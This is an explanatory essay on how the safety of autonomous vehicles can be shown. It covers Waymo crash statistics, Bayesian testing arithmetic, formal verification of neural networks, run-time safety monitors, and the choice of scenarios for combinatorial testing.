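By the time the fleet reaches the street, the company will have results from track tests and simulations, and perhaps a record from another town. The zero-failure formula doesn't use any of this evidence. *Bayesian* methods use it to set a *prior*, which states how probable each possible crash rate was before the new test, and then update the prior with the test's results. This gives the probability that the fleet meets the limit, which is what most people wrongly think 95% confidence means.

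In the simplest version, the company values its earlier evidence as if it were a number of clean miles already driven. If that number is b, then after m more clean miles the probability that the crash rate is below the limit R is

1 − exp(−R(b + m))

With no earlier evidence, b is zero and the company needs 3.0 million miles, as before. If the evidence counts as 2 million clean miles, the company needs only 1 million more, which takes 500 days instead of 4.1 years. But counting it as 2 million miles means being 86% sure, before the test begins, that the vehicles meet the limit. A sceptical regulator might count the same evidence as half a million miles, which means being 39% sure, and would then ask for 2.5 million more miles, or about 3.4 years of testing.

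The two sides still disagree, but the method lets them argue about how many real miles a thousand simulated ones are worth. Strigini (2025) described a similar benefit in a workshop talk. Writing out the probabilities behind a claim may show that the claim is outlandish, while a more modest one could be proved once someone finds the evidence that the argument turns out to need.

For aircraft software, though, a prior does not help much unless it is already very strong. By this arithmetic, someone with no earlier evidence who has watched a program run for a year without failing should give it only an even chance of running another year without failing. That year adds fewer than 9,000 hours of evidence, so a claim of one failure in ten billion hours would rest almost entirely on the prior.

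### What 271 million robotaxi miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, too few to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the company is adding about 50 million miles a quarter, roughly nine times the pace of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. At that rate, it would finish the delivery company's 3.0 million miles in under a week.

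Waymo publishes its crash counts beside the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Some of the totals below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

| Crashes in which | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% fewer |
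| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| A pedestrian was injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| A cyclist was injured | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| A motorcyclist was injured | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Streetsblog quoted 92% for injury crashes, but that is closer to Waymo's figure for serious-injury crashes. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, that paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than for human drivers.

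The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and tried to account for minor collisions that only driverless fleets report. They read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and did not belong to a famous company. They concluded that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the 736 incidents they studied, which came from all companies.

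That left Waymo's driverless cars with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, it is 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The agreement is reassuring, but the two comparisons use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes from the whole urban area. For crashes of all kinds, they found Waymo's rate only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though Austin had too few crashes for that difference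 to mean much.

Fifty million miles were also too few to show whether the rates of crashes with cyclists and pedestrians differed from those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. They counted only one crash with a pedestrian. Waymo's newer and larger data show a difference for both groups, though the comparison uses Waymo's benchmark.

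Some of the improvement may have little to do with how well the cars drive. A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, and about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags still go off in empty cars, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This answers the objection well, at least for crashes hard enough to set off an airbag.

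Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may largely measure the effect of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars. The study was still under peer review when Waymo described it. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, worries that overall safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and traffic jams, a concern that crash rates can't settle.

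David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". His conclusion covers only Waymo. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without them.

### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo itself says that it has not driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

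Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million Waymo miles they studied, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have none about one time in three.

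The total of 271 million miles is nearly the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes this as the only death in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. The death counts even though the Waymo car was hit from behind, because the figures for human drivers also include such deaths.

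One death raises the requirement at the national rate from 275 million to 435 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found a higher rate for city streets. At that rate, Waymo has driven more than the roughly 215 million miles required with one fatal crash, but less than the roughly 285 million required with two. The published count has a gap in early 2025, so there could have been more than one fatal crash. Waymo's combined total for serious injuries and deaths suggests there were no more than three, unless some police reports are missing.

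So the answer on deaths currently depends on one or two crashes and on the choice of benchmark, which is too weak a basis for a claim. That may change within a year, when Waymo will reach 435 million miles at its present pace. That would be enough if it has had only one fatal crash and has no more. A more modest improvement would take longer to show. A fleet that halved the national death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it, by the same arithmetic as the last row of the five tests above. That is about nine years at Waymo's pace.

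### New software, old miles

Every calculation so far assumes that the crash rate stays the same throughout the test. A software update can change that rate, and the miles driven before the update then reflect only the old software's rate.

If the delivery company updates its driving software every three months, each version drives about 180,000 miles. Having no injury crashes over that distance shows, with 95% confidence, only that the version has fewer than about 16 per million miles. The company could run for ten years without driving any version far enough to test its claim.

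Combining the miles from all versions gives a larger total, but the resulting crash rate is an average across versions rather than the rate of the current one. Suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over its first 250 million miles, and then a bad update raises the rate to 1.5 for the next 20 million. The combined rate is 0.67, only slightly above the original 0.6, although the vehicles now on the road have injury crashes at two and a half times the earlier rate.

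Waymo combines the data from its different versions. It reasonably explains that splitting the data would leave too little in each part, and adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. It uses a separate process before release to judge whether each new version is safe. At 50 million miles a quarter, it could also check injuries version by version, since human drivers would have nearly 190 injury crashes over that distance on Waymo's benchmark. They would have only about one fatal crash, so Waymo can't learn much about deaths from a single quarter's driving.

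Repairs raise the same difficulty. When the delivery company has a crash and fixes the fault that caused it, the managers will want to strike that crash from the record. The corrected software may well be safer, but it has driven no miles, and the correction could have introduced a new fault. If the company drops the crash because the software has changed, it can't keep counting the crash-free miles that the old software drove.

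Miles driven before an update keep some value as evidence. If the update changes only how the parcel compartment unlocks, nearly all of them still count. If it replaces the part that recognises pedestrians, the company should count very few of them towards its pedestrian claim until it has retested the new version. For changes in between, the company has to judge how far the effects can spread, which is difficult to know from reading the change itself if the software learned its behaviour from examples.

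## Proving some behaviour and limiting the rest

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. It could therefore settle some questions that would take the delivery fleet decades of driving to answer. But every proof depends on assumptions. A proof about the delivery vehicles' top speed might have the following parts.

| Part | For the speed limit |
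|---|---|
| Property | The vehicle never exceeds 25 mph |
| Model | The speed-limiting code, with equations for how the motor and brakes respond |
| Range of inputs | Every speed that the driving software could request |
| Assumptions | The speed sensor is accurate to within 1%, and no hill in the district is steeper than 10% |

The proof covers the code and the equations. If a mechanic fits larger wheels, the sensor will read low and the real vehicle can exceed 25 mph, even though the mathematics is correct.

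### Forty-five small networks for aircraft

The best-known proofs about a neural network in a safety system concern ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

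Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so a fault can lie between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) aimed to rule out such faults with a program that searches for an input that breaks a stated property. If the program shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

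Each ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes of a common type called a ReLU. A node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If it were known which nodes output zero, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes with two states each have about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing values that violate the ReLU rule and correcting them one node at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of a node, only when it has had to correct that node repeatedly. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

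These are four of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best option | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 7.8 hours in total |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 of 45 networks | 4.6 days in total for the 41 |
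| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Unfinished for the one network checked | Ran out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked | 11.1 hours |

The false result exposed a fault that had also turned up in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is far away, failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the property itself was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which turned out to be acceptable.

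The first property in the table covers only aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and each flying at more than 650 mph, so they are less than a second from meeting. The proof rules out a badly wrong answer at that point but does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. Showing that would require combining the method with an analysis of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. They also warned that the program's results were not fully guaranteed because of rounding errors in its arithmetic.

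### What the tools could prove by 2026

Those running times have since fallen. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. The contest included 186 problems made from the same ten ACAS Xu properties. Three of the 13 programs solved every one within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winning program solved many of them in about two seconds each.

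The programs can also handle some far larger networks. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. These properties concern limited changes to particular pictures, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528.

Traffic signs were much harder. The contest had 45 problems about small changes to pictures of road signs, using networks at most a hundredth the size of that image classifier. No program proved any of them, and for 36 the winner found a counterexample, a small change to the picture that made the network misread the sign.

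Difficulty therefore depends on the type of network and the range of inputs as well as on size, but size can make a large difference. In the worst case, each extra ReLU node doubles the number of combinations, and nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth for every network. One contributor to the contest ran the winning program on 10,000 problems for each of several image classifiers. The program ran out of time on 6.6% of the problems for one classifier and 14.3% for a wider version of the same design. For another pair, which the contributor had trained to resist larger changes, widening made almost no difference.

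The verification programs also make mistakes. The winner gave one incorrect result and another program gave 94, a count that includes faults reported without a valid example. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so a claimed proof stands unless another program finds a counterexample. In one set of 200 image problems, the program that came tenth overall claimed 200 proofs, compared with the winner's 123. Those claims may be right, but the set excluded problems where a standard search had found a counterexample, so a false claim would be hard to catch. Ladner and colleagues eventually want programs to produce proofs that others can check.

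### Why nobody can prove the whole vehicle safe

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write down because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera on a delivery vehicle instead produces a long list of brightness values. Proving that the vehicle always detects a pedestrian would require defining which of the possible lists show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, which is largely why developers train a network to detect pedestrians.

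Researchers usually start instead from a picture whose content they know and try to prove that small changes to it don't alter the network's answer. One set of problems in the 2026 contest lets the camera move by around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the delivery vehicle travels in about a millionth of a second at 25 mph. The best programs proved 93 of the 100 cases.

Another approach uses a second network to draw road scenes from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle ahead. A verification program can then check every scene the second network would draw from a given range of those numbers. Of 21 such problems, the best programs proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. But even a complete set of proofs would apply only to the drawn scenes, and a real street may contain things the second network never draws.

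A proof about the whole vehicle would also need a model of everyone else on the street. If that model assumes pedestrians never move faster than 2 metres a second, the proof doesn't cover a child who runs. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) lists what engineers normally assume when they test automated driving: the brakes and steering work, the road markings are clear, there are no temporary roadworks, and everyone obeys traffic law. Real streets break at least one of these assumptions every day. The paper concludes that nobody can yet obtain strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of these systems.

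The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accordingly recommends formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

### A small limit that a monitor enforces

The delivery company can leave its driving software unproved and prove a much smaller claim about a *run-time monitor*, a simpler, separately checked component that overrides the software when it is about to break a limit. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a secondary one that follows the control laws of the older, simpler 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the 747's design.

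Engineers call the general design the *Simplex architecture*. It has a main controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safety controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. In the delivery vehicle, they would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The driving software proposes a command, such as to continue at 25 mph.
2. The decision module works out what would happen if the vehicle followed that command for one more cycle and then braked.
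3. If the vehicle could still stop in time, the decision module passes the command to the motor and brakes.
4. If it couldn't, the decision module hands control to the safety controller, which brakes.
5. The driving software gets control back once the gap is comfortably above the minimum, so that control doesn't flick back and forth.

The engineers have to prove that the safety controller works from every state in which it might take over. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls these "recoverable states". A crash record loses much of its value when the driving software is updated, but the proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how that software makes its decisions. The company can therefore update the software every three months without redoing the proof, as long as the update doesn't change the monitor or the brakes.

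The safety controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops military jets from flying into the ground. Its safety controller has one preset manoeuvre, to roll and then pull up. ASTM F3269, an aviation industry standard, describes how to use this kind of run-time protection to limit complex functions that are hard to verify by ordinary means.

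Some safety controllers are too complex to prove safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. In simulations, their method prevented collisions between groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

All these designs depend on the monitor running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the decision module or the safety controller, the guarantee no longer holds. The delivery company should therefore run the monitor on a separate computer from the driving software.

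### Keeping 21 metres clear

Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 25 mph (11.18 m/s), the monitor and brakes take 0.5 seconds to react, and the vehicle then slows at 4 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate b, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/2b = 5.6 + 15.6 = 21.2 metres

The monitor must therefore keep a little over 21 metres clear in front of the vehicle. This limit applies to any solid object that a sensor detects in the vehicle's path, so it doesn't require a definition of "pedestrian". The proof takes a few lines of school physics, plus a check that the code does the same calculation.

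The next table shows what happens when one of its assumptions is false. In each case, a person is standing still in the road 21.2 metres ahead.

| What goes wrong | Speed when the vehicle reaches the person |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 mph |
| A wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s² | 12.5 mph |
| The reaction takes 1 second | 15 mph |
| The sensor detects the person only at 12 metres | 19 mph |
| The sensor never detects the person | 25 mph |

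The company can plan for the wet road, where the vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 26.4 metres to stop from 25 mph. In rain, the monitor can either require that much clear road ahead or slow the vehicle to 22 mph, which brings the stopping distance back to 21 metres. The monitor then needs to detect a wet road reliably, and wet leaves or ice might reduce braking even further.

A missed detection is worse because a larger gap doesn't help if the monitor hasn't registered that anyone is there. If the monitor gets people's positions from the driving software, a single mistake in that software makes both fail. A separate sensor that only measures distance makes this less likely, though dirt or heavy rain could still block both sensors at once.

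A person can also appear too close when every sensor is working. If someone steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, the vehicle has no more room to stop than it has after a late detection. It can be sure of stopping within 12 metres only at 18 mph or less. At 5 metres from the van the limit is about 10 mph, and it falls towards zero as the vehicle gets closer. A monitor that enforced this guarantee would never let the vehicle pass a parked van, so its design has to include some assumption about how people behave.

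### A driving rule with stated assumptions

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The company concedes that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it. Its alternative, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. Each rule has a condition that the vehicle must maintain, such as a minimum gap, and a "proper response", such as braking, for when the condition fails.

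For a vehicle following a car on a one-way road, the minimum gap is

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B

The vehicle travels at speed v, takes time t to respond, accelerates at no more than a before it responds, and then brakes at rate b. The car ahead travels at speed w and can brake no harder than B. The first three terms give the vehicle's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while braking.

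Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 mph and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s². The delivery vehicle is already at its top speed, so a is zero and the gap is 5.6 + 15.6 − 7.8, or 13.4 metres. That is nearly 8 metres less than it needs for a stationary object, and it leaves less room for other drivers to cut in.

The shorter gap depends on the assumption about the car ahead. If that car hits a lorry and stops dead, the delivery vehicle will run into it at nearly 18 mph. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies RSS rules, likewise assumes that acceleration, braking and reaction time stay within limits and that the cars start a safe distance apart. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) adds that the proofs need other road users to keep to certain constraints.

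*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that RSS is more a way to break safety down into conditions that people can check than a method of driving, which makes it suitable for a monitor. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) puts RSS into the Simplex architecture, where the decision module checks the RSS condition and the safety controller carries out the proper response.

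Even a perfect RSS proof would not establish the delivery company's main claim. RSS is meant to stop a vehicle from causing a crash, while the company's limit counts every injury crash, whoever is at fault.

### Stopping for nothing

A monitor can also be too cautious. The Mobileye paper warns that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic. If the delivery vehicle's monitor treats a blowing plastic bag or steam from a drain as a solid object, the vehicle will brake for it. One such mistake every 50 miles would mean 40 needless stops a day across the fleet. A driver following too closely may hit a vehicle that stops for no visible reason, and a stopped vehicle can block an ambulance.

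The company could set the monitor to brake only after the sensor has detected an object three times in a row. If the sensor takes ten readings a second, this would remove most one-off errors but add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. The vehicle would travel another 2.2 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to keep 23.4 metres clear instead of 21.2. More objects would fall inside the longer distance, and some would cause needless stops. The extra readings also wouldn't prevent needless stops caused by steam that hangs over the road for several seconds.

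The company can't choose these settings by proof alone, because it has to measure how often the sensor misses people, how often it detects things that aren't there, and how well the brakes work in the wet. The safety case must then combine those measurements with the proof. To show with 95% confidence that the sensor misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 encounters without a miss, by the same arithmetic as for crash-free miles. At ten minutes each on one test track, they would take 208 days of continuous testing, and the result would apply only to the kinds of pedestrian, light and weather that the testers had included.

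## Choosing which situations to test

Each run takes ten minutes, so the delivery company can test only a small part of the 65,536 combinations on its list. A fault that appears only in the untested combinations will still be there when the system is fielded, so which combinations the company tests matters as much as how many.

### From streets to a list

The operating domain is a single district, so a surveyor can visit every street and record how the streets differ, such as in layout, parking and lighting. That could reveal the shopping street without kerbs, if the surveyor thinks to check for kerbs. Since there is only one such street, the company can write a few tests for it instead of adding a ninth condition to the whole list.

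The testers then choose values for each variable. Speed varies continuously, so testers who pick 10, 15, 20 and 25 mph assume that a vehicle that behaves well at 15 and 20 will also behave well at 17. Broad values can hide differences, since "rain" includes drizzle and cloudbursts. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that variables defined at too high or too low a level make coverage harder to achieve. The company keeps fog and snow on the list, although its claim excludes them, because the vehicles have to detect both and stop somewhere safe.

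Deleting combinations that look impossible can remove real situations. For example, testers might assume that a car can't arrive from the left or right on a straight street or a bend with no side roads, although a pedestrian or cyclist can. But a car could pull out of a driveway. Ruling out cars from those two directions on those two layouts removes four groupings of layout, road user and direction. Each grouping occurs with 1,024 settings of the other five conditions, so the testers would delete 4,096 combinations.

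### Crash records, hazards and logs

A list of conditions describes the setting but gives little information about how events unfold, so testers also collect scenarios. Li and colleagues describe several sources: crash reports, which researchers sort into typical patterns of events before a crash; detailed maps, which show the kinds of junction; and recordings from cars on the road. Random routes are a poor substitute. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has only two roundabouts in its ten built-in maps, so a random route will seldom reach one.

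Crash records mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers. A missing kerb rarely causes a person to drive in among shoppers, so those records would give the company no reason to test the shopping street. In hazard analysis, engineers take one function of the system, such as detecting a pedestrian, and ask what could make it fail or act too late. Low sun, a dirty lens and an open van door would each be a scenario to test, even if no such crash has ever happened. Once vehicles are running, their logs of hard braking and near misses add more scenarios, but only from places the vehicles already go.

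The company now has more scenarios than it can run, so it must rank them. It can multiply how often each situation occurs by the chance of injury if the vehicle handles it badly. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Times per 10,000 encounters | Chance of injury if the vehicle gets it wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses in plain view | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Car ahead brakes | 800 | 2% | 16 |
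| Child steps out from behind a parked van | 5 | 60% | 3 |

The child's situation comes last. This looks wrong because the product leaves out how often the vehicle mishandles each situation. If the vehicle mishandles one in 100,000 encounters with an adult and one in 50 with a hidden child, the child's situation causes about 67 times as many injuries. The company doesn't know those failure rates before testing, so it would do better to give every severe situation a minimum number of runs and use the product only to divide the remaining runs.

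Testing rare situations more often than they occur distorts the overall failure rate, but testers can correct for this with *importance sampling*. Suppose hidden children make up half of the test encounters but only 5 in 10,000 real ones. Each failure with a hidden child then counts as one-thousandth of a failure in the estimate. Any error in the 5 in 10,000 figure carries over into the estimate.

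### The road standards and the long tail

ISO 21448 is the main international standard for this work on road vehicles. It covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns the dangers that remain when all of a vehicle's parts work but its technology has limits or someone misuses it. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), developers have to look for potential "triggering events" and reduce the known and unknown hazardous scenarios with each round. In practice, they find a trigger, fix the weakness it exposed, add the scenario to a catalogue and look again.

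ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate an automated driving system through scenarios during development. It applies to limited-access highways, so the delivery company could use the procedure but would have to supply its own scenarios.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises a serious difficulty with the catalogue approach. If dangerous events have a "heavy tail", meaning that a great many kinds are each very rare, finding enough of them may cost more than anyone can afford. Compare two imaginary fleets, each with one dangerous event per million miles:

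- In one fleet, ten kinds of event are responsible, each occurring once in 10 million miles. After 50 million miles the developer has very probably met and fixed all ten.
- In the other, 10,000 kinds are responsible, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After 100 million miles the developer has fixed about 100 of them, and 99% of the danger remains.

Both developers can show a growing catalogue and a long list of repairs. Whether the same kinds of event keep recurring is a better sign of which fleet a developer has.

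Frequencies are also hard to obtain. According to the 2023 study, existing crash data, weather records and road-maintenance reports were not made for this purpose, and triggering conditions depend on one another. For example, the company can't multiply the frequency of rain by the frequency of people running into the road to find how often both happen together, because people run more when it rains.

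### What each measure of coverage misses

The Department of Defense guidebook treats coverage as the range of input conditions, and combinations of them, under which people understand the system. It lists factors such as sun angle, wind, wildlife, bystanders and an adversary's actions, and estimates that the combinations could easily number "billions to trillions". Fifteen conditions with four values each have more than a billion combinations, and twenty have more than a trillion.

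Testers use several simpler measures, and each can look good while important situations remain untested.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | The amount of operation | Rare situations that never came up |
| Code executed | The instructions that ran | How a learned component treats unfamiliar inputs |
| Scenarios run | The number of staged events | Repetition, if many events are nearly the same |
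| Requirements tested | The written requirements that have a test | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Combinations of conditions | The values that have appeared together | Conditions missing from the list, and timing |

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, also distinguishes a situation, the arrangement before a simulation begins, from a scenario, the way events develop over time. Testing every situation can therefore leave many scenarios untested.

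Li and colleagues show how a count of scenarios can mislead. An automatic test generator produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in a crash. Only four of those crashes were distinct, so a developer who fixed all four faults could report 52 solved crashes. The other 48 repeated the four with changes that should not have mattered to the vehicle, such as an extra object off to one side.

They are harsher about distance and time, which they call "often not technically tenable" as measures because neither shows how closely the test conditions match real life. One of them, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, goes further in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), writing that simulated miles have "no technical value" as a criterion, since a developer must still explain how they correspond to real ones. He would require evidence that tests cover the variety of road layouts and the variety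 of movements on each. He also notes that code coverage has no equivalent for neural networks.

This criticism is right about coverage, but real miles are still useful. In ordinary traffic, situations come up as often as they really do, so Waymo could measure its injury rate without first listing everything its cars might meet. Those miles are much weaker evidence about a situation the cars have met only twice, or about another town. In simulation, situations come up at realistic rates only if someone has set those rates.

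### Covering every pair

In *combinatorial testing*, testers run a subset of the possible combinations, chosen so that every pair of values, or every group of three, appears at least once. For example, three conditions with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did much to develop the method for software.

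| Test | Light | Weather | Person crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Child |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Child |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Adult |

A vehicle that misses children at night would fail test 3. A vehicle that misses children only on rainy nights would pass all four.

The delivery company's eight conditions form 28 pairs of conditions, and each of those has 16 pairs of values, which makes 448. One test includes 28 of them, so covering all 448 takes at least 16 tests. That minimum is achievable with up to five conditions but not with eight. A simple method covers eight in 28 tests, if the testers number each condition's values from 1 to 4:

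1. Write 16 tests that include every pair of values among the first four conditions.
2. In each test, copy the four numbers into the other four conditions. The only pairs still missing are those in which a condition and its copy have different numbers.
3. Add 12 tests in which the first four conditions all have one number and the other four all have a different one.

The 28 tests take less than five hours on one track, while testing every combination would take 455 days. Covering all 3,584 groups of three values takes at least 64 tests, and a similar copying method does it in 112, or about 19 hours. Computer searches can shorten both lists somewhat. The lists also grow slowly as conditions are added. Twenty conditions have a trillion combinations, but repeating the copying step covers every pair in 40 tests.

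Some combinations are impossible. If one of the 28 tests puts a car to the left of a street with no side road, the testers can't just delete it, because it may be the only test that covers some of its other pairs. They have to rearrange the list and may need an extra test or two.

### Do only a few conditions matter at once?

Covering pairs makes sense if most failures depend on only one or two conditions. NIST's researchers examined failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. One or two conditions had triggered most of them, and none needed more than six. This fits the way people write programs, since faulty code often runs only when an "if" statement's one or two conditions are met. But some failures needed three or more conditions, and the 28 tests can include at most 44% of the groups of three.

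The case is weaker for a system that has learned its behaviour. A neural network responds to brightness values, and the eight conditions are only the testers' description of the scene. Li and colleagues tried eight publicly available driving programs in simulation and found that details with no bearing on safety could change what a program did. One program merged safely ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the junction. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference, the program waited for both cars to go by. In earlier tests, rotating the whole scene on the map had turned a pass into a failure.

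Both results show that the condition that causes a failure may be one no tester would put on the list, and covering more pairs from that list would not reveal it. Neither result shows how many conditions it takes to make a learned system fail.

In the same experiments, five of the eight driving programs failed some cases that were easier than ones they passed. Testers therefore can't rely on the worst values alone, although they often assume that a vehicle that passes a hard case will pass an easier one. Among the four programs that relied on a neural network for the whole driving task, such failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of cases in the kinds of scenario where they occurred. Testers can search for hard cases to add to a test list, but they still need to include easier ones.

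Testers also assume that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre safely would also complete it safely if it started partway through. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*. Seven of the eight programs lacked it when braking, and all eight lacked it when accelerating. Apollo, one of the eight, needed 26 metres more to stop from about 62 mph when it began braking at that speed than when it slowed to that speed after starting to brake at 67 mph. Another program crossed a junction safely, then hit a car when the testers restarted it from a point on that safe path.

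A good stop from 25 mph is therefore weak evidence about a stop from 15, so the delivery company needs to run separate tests from each starting speed. The monitor is easier to test because it brakes at a constant rate, and Li and colleagues show that constant braking is determinate. They want developers to design the driving software itself to have both properties, but they find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee the first for a program that is one large network.

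Failures can also be intermittent. If a certain pair of values makes the vehicle fail one time in ten, the company needs 29 runs with that pair for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating the whole 28-test list 29 times takes 812 runs, or less than six days. If the testers renumber the values before each repeat, they also cover many new groups of three without adding runs.

### Estimating what is still unseen

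Events that are not on the list will still happen on the street, and the company can estimate how often. The *Good-Turing rule* estimates the chance that the next event is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 15 kinds appeared exactly once in 5,000 encounters, that chance is about 15/5,000, or 0.3%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to Good and Turing's work on breaking the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

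To see why, suppose the 5,000 encounters are shuffled. The last one is new only if no other encounter is of its kind, which is true of 15 of the 5,000. If the fleet has 1,000 encounters a day, it should expect about three a day of a kind it has not encountered before. Most will be harmless, such as someone pushing a piano along the gutter.

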